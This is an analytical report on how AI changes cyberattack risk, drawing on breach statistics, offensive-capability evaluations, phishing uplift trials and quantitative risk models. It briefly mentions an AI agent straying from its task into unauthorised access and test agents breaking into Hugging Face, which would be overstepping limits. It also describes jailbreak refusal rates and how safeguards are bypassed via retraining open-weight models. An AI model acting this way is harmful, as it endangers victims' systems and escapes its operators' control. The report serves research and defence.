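The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known industry count, the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Flaws were the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon changed how it counts stolen credentials, but CPO Magazine notes that flaws would still lead by a wide margin under the old method.

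Verizon connects the change with AI. Its press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes AI as speeding up attacks "from months to hours". This is hard to test because the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon acknowledges in the press release that the data predate the latest advances in frontier models. Attackers were already using AI by then, but the data don't cover the period after much stronger models and ready-made frameworks became available.

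Other organisations then made stronger claims than Verizon had. Thailand's national computer emergency team claimed in the headline of its summary that Verizon's report had revealed AI-assisted exploitation and cyberattacks in 31% of recent breaches (ThaiCERT, 2026). The 31% is actually the share of breaches in which attackers exploited any flaw, with or without AI.

### From a flaw found to a flaw fixed or exploited

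A software flaw harms nobody until an attacker uses it, so counts of flaws don't measure harm. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed.

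Most of the flaws behind the doubling in recorded flaws were probably there already, and AI made it easier to look for them. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year. Much of the surge comes from defenders' work. For example, Martin reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

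If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. This seems to conflict with the British officials' remark that exploitation had not risen to match. They may have meant the number of attacks, since one exploited flaw can lead to a single attack or to ten thousand. The share for 2026 may also grow, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw long after its discovery.

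Following one flaw helps show where AI makes a difference. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, then write, test and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the software still has to install the patch. Attackers may find the flaw independently before the release, or work it out from the patch afterwards and look for organisations that have not installed it.

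AI can help with every step, but it has sped up finding flaws far more visibly than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, in connection with Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access for defenders. VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4% (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The true share may be higher if the ledger lags behind the maintainers' work, and some reports may be too recent for maintainers to have acted on them.

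Suppose a model finds a hundred real flaws a month in a project whose volunteers can fix twenty. The backlog grows by eighty a month, and a better model makes it grow faster unless it also supplies patches that the volunteers can trust. Until a patch exists, secrecy is the main protection, but it protects less when an attacker can search the same code with a similar model. Attackers still have to find each flaw themselves, and a flaw in an obscure feature may not be worth the effort.

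The delay between a patch's release and its installation probably matters more at present, because by then the flaw is public. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). CPO Magazine reports that they partly fixed another 58% and did nothing about 16%. Some of the partial fixes may be due to old systems that could not take the patch. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year.

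These delays help explain how AI-assisted attacks could spread in the autumn without any new weaknesses. The surge in discovered flaws may lengthen the delays for a while, since the same staff will have more patches to install. Most of those patches won't prevent an attack, because attackers never use most flaws, but staff can't be sure beforehand which ones they will use.

### Why the totals don't give AI's share

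Victims rarely see an attacker's tools. A hospital may have a copy of a phishing email but be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Its servers may record every command an intruder ran, but not who or what chose them. If the attacker used AI only to prepare, by studying the target or writing malware, the hospital may find no sign of AI use.

Popular frameworks are a partial exception because investigators learn to recognise them. The NCSC named Artex as the framework receiving most attention in November, and Martin mentions reports that it was behind a breach at the European Commission the month before. A state group that builds its own framework would be much harder to identify. Counts of recognised AI attacks will therefore overrepresent those that use widely downloaded frameworks.

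Differences in detection can distort AI's apparent share of attacks even when defenders correctly identify which of the attacks they detect used AI. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 attacks, 100 use AI agents. Defenders notice 30% of the ordinary attacks and, because agents are noisy, 60% of the attacks that use them. They record 270 ordinary attacks and 60 agent attacks, so AI's apparent share is 18% when the real one is 10%. If the next generation of agents is quieter and defenders notice only 15% of agent attacks, the apparent share drops to about 5%, even though the real share is still 10%.

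The counts can't be pooled because they measure different things. Japan counts reports from companies that handle personal data, the NCSC counts attacks that it judged to need its help, and Verizon counts confirmed breaches that its contributors chose to share. A new legal duty to report would also raise a national total even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

### The withdrawn 80 percent figure

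*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a widely criticised paper, examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to attackers who used AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a security vendor.

The paper calculates the percentage by labelling whole gangs as "AI-enabled". It lists eight, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and the 2,272 is the total number of attacks by all eight. This method would count every attack by a gang that had used a chatbot once to improve an email. The executive summary omits the qualification and states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

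The paper gives little evidence even for its labels. For four of the groups, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, its list cites only CISA advisories. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of them mention AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page whose title is a prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. The list's most direct source is about FunkSec, which a security company had described as allegedly powered by AI, but FunkSec carried out fewer than 3% of the attacks. The paper also calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, though both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that needed no AI.

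The paper had been public for about six months when security researchers noticed it. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. MIT had taken it offline by 31 October 2025, and TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* attributes the withdrawal to widespread criticism.

Beaumont then made too strong a claim of his own. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he argued that incident responders keep finding the same ways in, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The responders' data are good evidence that AI had not opened new ways in, but they don't show that attackers worked without it. Attackers who get in with a stolen password can still use a model, and Anthropic had already described a ransomware seller who seemed to depend on one. The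 share of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 that involved AI was very probably far below 80%, but nobody has good grounds for a particular smaller number.

### Which attackers the counts cover

Criminal groups are the best covered of the five categories, because a ransom gang has to announce itself to get paid and companies often have to report the theft of personal data. Even for these groups, the number of incidents is a weak guide to harm. New Zealand's NCSC attributed 91% of reported losses in the second quarter to 49 of 1,129 incidents. Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of one attack in 2025 at about £196 million.

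States appear mainly in government counts. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive at RUSI, a British defence think tank. It reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, about 75% of them with suspected links to states. No count includes espionage that has not been discovered. The counts do include attacks by individuals, but mostly don't identify them as such. The Japanese table, for example, does not distinguish individuals from gangs.

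Incident counts include almost no catastrophic attacks. Infosecurity Magazine notes that none of Britain's 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025 reached the top category, a national cyber emergency. Even a hundred thousand small thefts are little help in estimating the chance of one national disaster. A simple count also gives a near miss the same weight as a stolen customer list. In December 2025, for example, attackers struck Poland's energy grid, and Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service. Constantin reports that, according to the NCSC's review, 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked.

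The totals may already include unintended AI attacks under the wrong heading. A company that loses data to an AI agent that strayed from its task will report unauthorised access, and none of these counts has a category for attacks nobody intended.

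## What controlled tests show about AI's attacking ability

In a controlled test, researchers choose the model, the target and the time limit, so they can isolate AI's contribution to an attack, which incident counts can't do. The tests are less realistic than real attacks, because the target is a copy or a simulation and usually nobody defends it. Most tests use one of three designs: a single puzzle, a benchmark built from known software flaws, or a cyber range, which is a simulated network the model must work through from start to finish.

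### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a small system. The model has to find the weakness, exploit it and return the string, so success is easy to check. AISI has 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test separate skills, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

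Tests of this design are now nearly too easy to measure further progress. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and none completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. AISI averages only five runs for each model, so a gap of a few points isn't enough to tell which model is better.

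AISI also uses its puzzles to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too.

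At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about two years. Mythos Preview came out roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the most capable model at hacking when it came out, so the comparison could overstate the improvement.

The figures are uncertain at the top end for other reasons too. Human experts have made timed attempts at only a little over a third of the tasks, and the remaining times are estimates. The longest task is 12 hours, so the tests can't measure where the newest models begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time. METR's separate measurements of programming tasks support the general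 direction and imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

### Benchmarks of known flaws

Unlike puzzles, which are designed to have a solution, real software flaws may not be exploitable, and many can only crash a program. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn such a crash into a working attack. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 exercises based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to produce an exploit that runs code without permission. A flag proves that the exploit worked, and a second AI model reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw. On 58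 cases that people had also judged, one such checker agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

In the main runs, the researchers switched off the usual protections, such as placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. They then repeated every successful exercise with the protections on.

| Model | Exercises solved, protections off | Solved again, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
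| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Real attackers usually face these defences, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what they could do. These old defences stopped about 70% of the successes Mythos Preview had without them, more than 80% of GPT-5.5's, all but 3 of GPT-5.4's 54, and all of those from the four weakest models.

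Other features of the test make the models look worse than they are. Some of the flaws can't lead to an attack of this kind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60 to 70% can, which would mean that Mythos Preview solved more than a quarter of the solvable exercises. The count also leaves out 69 cases in which Mythos Preview captured the flag through a different flaw from the one it was given, and 90 such cases for GPT-5.5, though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The two-hour limit also lowered Mythos Preview's score. When given six hours, it was still solving new exercises near the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about thirty minutes.

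GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per exercise. Its total cost for the benchmark, including failed attempts, works out to about $260 for each of its 120 working exploits.

By autumn these scores were out of date. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a smaller set of browser flaws, but only 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt that benchmark with flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included discussions of the older ones, in which case 100% overstates its ability to attack something new. Either way, the 39% score is more useful to an organisation worried about recently discovered flaws.

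### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A model that can break into individual systems may still fail to complete a longer attack. Cyber ranges test whether it can string many steps together, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes. AISI's first such range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent begins without a password and has to reach a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

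In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 runs, and it finished in 3 of 10 in AISI's next published results. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

With only ten runs, a gap as wide as 3 against 6 would appear by luck more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had never finished it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 runs.

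Both networks were easy targets. AISI had planted weaknesses for the models to find, nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agent also started inside the network, as if an attacker had already broken in. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after gaining access. The furniture maker with the outdated server fits that description quite well, but a bank does not.

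### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The simulated network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately include a way for attackers to get through. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

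| Model, safeguards off | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

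This result is unlikely to be luck, since a model that solved the range 78% of the time would manage twelve successes in a row only about once in twenty tries. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models' methods also surprised AISI. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Solving a range is a different task from building one, so the contrast some newspapers drew between the five hours of the best run and the five months of construction is misleading.

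The most important limit is that no security team was there to investigate alerts, cancel stolen passwords or disconnect machines during the attack, although the network had automatic controls. A company with good monitoring would have up to 15 hours to notice a typical run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, suggests that defenders could still detect the model. GPT-6 Astra solved every network attack exercise in Irregular's set of individual challenges, but it scored only 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra did far better than Sol on Zero Energy, so attacking ability seems to have improved much faster than stealth.

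Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas the same model solved AISI's hardened network every time. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the evaluators used different targets. AISI's was also easier than intended because the models were mistakenly given too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but AISI treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold. The Zero Energy results are therefore evidence that the model can move through a network, but not that it can get into one. Help with moving through a network is what a gang lacks if it can get in by phishing but can't find its way around once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

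Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real staff, so the model has less to search but also fewer careless people to exploit. The agents also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skills, but the results are not a minimum success rate against real companies, because a team of defenders could lower the rate.

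The cost makes RAND's scale of attackers harder to apply. The scale limits an amateur operation to $1,000 and several days. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run fits within both limits but does work no amateur could have done alone. However, that price applies only if the attacker has the model without its safeguards, a version OpenAI doesn't sell to the public.

### Tests on power and water systems

Harm to a whole society would probably involve physical equipment, but far fewer tests cover attacks on it. In October 2026 the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about possible targets and had to assemble the steps toward a set objective. The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans, and three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of theirs (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting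 better at hacking power, water systems*).

Frenos tested only planning, and a plan that looks right may fail on real equipment. Industrial machines react badly to unexpected commands, so an attacker might accidentally stop a pump and reveal the intrusion. This fragility is also a concern, since Sabin points out that even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service.

The scores are also odd, because three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%. Refusals could explain this, or the simple scaffold may have suited some models badly. Outsiders can't check these explanations because Frenos didn't name the models. Frenos is also a security vendor with customers in the industries it is warning.

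Cooling Tower fills part of the gap because the agent had to carry out the attack, though only in a simulation. The first version of Mythos Preview scored zero because it got stuck in the ordinary office section of the range and never reached the industrial controls, so the score is no evidence that it would have been bad at attacking them. To cause a national blackout, an attacker would have to succeed at many sites, against operators who can switch to manual control, and no published test has measured anything like that.

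### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and gave only about 50 companies access. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that some critics thought the restrictions overblown or called them a publicity stunt. Some evidence supported the critics, since GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release.

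Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. Its main contribution was to separate finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two abilities that people had mixed up in the argument.

Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the two intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is better established than the size of its lead over GPT-5.5.

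The critics' comparison had two flaws. Some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. And on several benchmarks both models scored near the maximum, where a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score.

The critics had a stronger case about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using the model. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the spending.

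Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. AISLE, a startup, found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw in a passage of code is easier than finding it in a large program, so this result narrows Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it. The second comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did noticeably better than earlier tools. People had already audited curl more than almost any other program, and several AI tools had reportedly scanned it, so there may have been little left to find. Curl is therefore a poor test of the model's limits, but the result is good evidence that earlier tools were already strong.

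XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, had ten experts try the model. The Decoder reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, which would matter more to an attacker on a budget than having the best model.

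The critics' weakest argument is that no catastrophe occurred. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with filters. When Wang and colleagues switched those filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. The absence of a catastrophe that spring therefore shows little about what either model could have done without such limits.

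By December the dispute mattered less. In the spring, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's attack testing for Project Glasswing, had predicted that Mythos would look "quite dumb" within a year. Since then, a competitor's models had solved a harder range in every completed run.

### How long safeguards hold

AISI tested these models with their safeguards off by arrangement with the developers. Criminals can't make that arrangement, but they can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. A common estimate is that the best open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, meaning that closed models first did four to six months ago what open-weight models can do today.

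Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026. If the estimated lag of four to six months holds for hacking, an open-weight model should have been able to do the same between August and October. That fits the NCSC's report of attackers using cheap open models that autumn but doesn't confirm the estimate, because weaker models can also run an attack on a company that hasn't installed its patches. By the same estimate, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and May 2027.

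Open-weight models may lag further behind in hacking than in other work. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 4 exercises in ExploitGym, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which was about three months old when the benchmark appeared in May. The lag on that test was therefore at least three months, and the scores give no upper limit. Frenos's results can't be used to estimate the lag in months, but they show that an attacker's success rate depends heavily on the choice of open-weight model. The strongest American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, a seventh of the rate of the strongest foreign one.

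While the lag lasts, safeguards on closed models make a real difference. OpenAI reports that in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These percentages don't show what share of attacks would be prevented. An attacker who can rephrase a request ten times, with an independent 8.5% chance each time, would get through at least once in about 59% of cases. But an intrusion needs many requests to succeed in a row, and repeated attempts may get the account closed. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want fuller access, according to Thesis9.

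Safeguards on closed models don't restrain someone who runs an open-weight model. Developers can train open-weight models to refuse some requests, and GLM-5.1 declined 23 of the ExploitGym exercises, but anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to comply. These safeguards therefore delay the spread of an ability by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

Defenders can use the delay of four to six months. If software makers search their code with the newest model and fix what it finds, an attacker with a model six months older will be looking for flaws that have already been removed. But the delay helps very little for the many organisations that don't install patches.

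### Experiments with people

A model that attacks a test network by itself demonstrates autonomy. Measuring uplift, or how much a model helps a human attacker, takes experiments with people. Researchers have run these mainly for phishing, where success is easy to count and a test email does no damage.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial that sent phishing emails to 112 people. Between 30% and 44% clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using expert rules. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool that looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal message. The messages got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human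 experts, while generic phishing emails got clicks from 12%.

The trial had 101 participants in four groups, or about 25 in each, which is too few to distinguish equal performance from a moderate difference. It also measured clicks on a link, which are only the start of an attack. The large gap between 12% and 54% shows the benefit of personal detail, which the human experts provided too. The AI's advantage was that it could research thousands of people as easily as one. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had expected automation to ease this trade-off between reach and tailoring.

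Heiding and Lermen followed this with *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), in which AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. That rate is worrying, but measuring uplift would require comparing it with the rate for emails written by people. All these trials used models that are now at least a year old. Newer models probably write no worse, but better writing may make little difference once a message already passes for genuine.

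Breaking into a system is harder to study. In the best-known trial, reported in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan and colleagues at Meta recruited 62 of the company's employees, half experienced in attacking systems and half novices. Each person first tried a hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

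With 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Practice on the first challenge should have helped on the second, which makes the lack of a clear improvement a little more convincing. But Llama 3 came out two years before any model finished The Last Ones, so the result doesn't show that today's models give novices little help.

No comparable trial with a 2026 model appears to be public, so claims that AI now lets an unskilled individual break into a well-run company depend on inference from other evidence. That inference is stronger than it used to be, because the models needed only a general goal on Zero Energy, and an agent that plans and carries out the attack itself leaves a novice much less to do. But the novice would still have to obtain a model without effective safeguards, connect it to working tools, choose a target, find a way in and avoid being caught.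 AISI's staff had done most of that for the model before its runs began.

Researchers could test what novices can do with AI by giving them a goal on a cyber range such as Zero Energy, an ordinary commercial account with its safeguards on, and no technical help. Until someone runs that test, there is stronger evidence about what experts can do with the strongest models than about what beginners can do with AI.

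## What expert judgement and risk models estimate

Tests measure what an AI system can do on a prepared network, but insurers and government ministers want to know how much extra harm to expect outside it. Nobody can observe that directly, so people estimate it. Some build risk models, splitting the harm into parts and estimating each numerically. Intelligence agencies and companies more often publish a judgement in words, sometimes with a probability.

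### Loss as a product of four numbers

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on measuring the risks of AI, published one of the first detailed risk models for AI-enabled attacks in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly loss from nine kinds of attack. For each kind they multiplied four numbers:

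yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminals each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and a yearly loss of $10 million. Suppose AI then brings in 20 more criminals, lets each criminal attempt 15 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 3%, while the cost of each success stays the same. The yearly loss becomes 120 × 15 × 3% × $500,000, or $27 million. No single increase is larger than 50%, but together they multiply the loss by 2.7, so a researcher who measured only the success rate would miss most of the change.

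Murray and colleagues divide each attack into ATT&CK tactics and assume that the attacker has to succeed at every one, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has four steps with chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, the whole attack works 2% of the time. Increasing the last step's chance from 20% to 30% raises the total to 3%. In another attack with a 2% chance of success, perfecting a step that already works 95% of the time would raise the total only to 2.1%. This arithmetic supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to look for the stages where attackers get stuck.

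When a step can be done in several ways, the risk model calculates its chance of success differently depending on the attack. Suppose an attacker knows two techniques for getting in, each with an independent 30% chance of success. If the attack needs both to work, the chance is 9%. If it needs only one and the attacker has time to try both, the chance is 51%. If there is time to try only one, the chance is 30%. An AI agent that works quickly could make time for both attempts, raising the chance from 30% to 51% without being any better at either technique.

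These rules simplify real attacks a good deal. Each step either works or fails, so the calculation can't represent an intruder who steals half the files. When an attacker has to move between machines several times, the calculation uses a single probability for all the moves together, although the second move is often easier once the first has worked. Murray and colleagues accept this because mapping every possible path would require more estimates than experts could supply.

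### Nine scenarios

Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a method. The attacker categories are based on RAND's operational capacity levels, which range from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5).

| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | The same | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
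| OC2 | The same | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to gain access for sale |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware with double extortion |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware with double extortion |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage, entering through the office network |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage, entering through the office network |
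| OC5 | Governments, defence firms and communications | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

The small and large versions are meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers attack bigger and better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues call this target uplift, and distinguish it from a higher chance of success and from a larger number of attacks.

The researchers chose nine scenarios, favouring attacks that have been common in the past and keeping only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine therefore partly reflects this selection, and it doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes riskier. The researchers also dropped combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That was a sensible assumption in 2025, but it is less safe now that a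 model with its safeguards off can cheaply cross AISI's hardest simulated network.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI first estimated each scenario without AI, using past incidents, official statistics and security companies' figures, mostly from the previous two or three years. A specialist checked each baseline. This approach assumes that AI was then too weak to help attackers, and the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of the paper's two benchmarks in May 2024, but the NCSC had judged in January 2024 that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree. If the baselines already include some help from AI, the risk model will underestimate AI's total contribution.

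The estimators then judged how each of the four numbers would change as AI improves, as measured by performance on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding. For example, the estimators judged how often a ransomware attack would succeed if the gang had a model that could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty.

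Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, which is where forecasts about future models are most needed.

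Nine people could not have estimated every number for nine scenarios, so SaferAI used language models to simulate experts for the rest. On the scenario that people had also estimated, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities, and so a lower total risk. The gap widened as the tasks became harder. The simulated estimates were also less uncertain than the human ones, but that is a poor reason to trust them more, because nine personas of a language model draw on much the same training text and may share the same mistakes. One human expert checked the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

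Finally, a method called Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates while preserving their uncertainty. A computer picks one value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the loss, then repeats this many times for each expert. The recorded losses show which totals are common and which are rare. They also show how much the uncertainty affects the result. In the invented example, suppose each of the four numbers is equally likely to be half or double the figure given. The yearly loss then ranges from $625,000 to $160 million. Its average is about $24 million instead of $10 million, a change almost as large as the one AI made, because the few very high results pull it up.

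### Higher risk in seven scenarios

SaferAI's estimated loss with the AI systems available at the time was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The lack of an increase in the other two is a little surprising, because the selection favoured scenarios where AI was expected to help. The estimates rose significantly again when SaferAI assumed that AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

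AI did not consistently help less skilled attackers more than more skilled ones, or the reverse. Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which used quite different data, also found that skill was a poor guide to risk. Neither result is strong by itself, but together they give reason to doubt the popular claims that AI mainly empowers amateurs and that only experts can make use of it.

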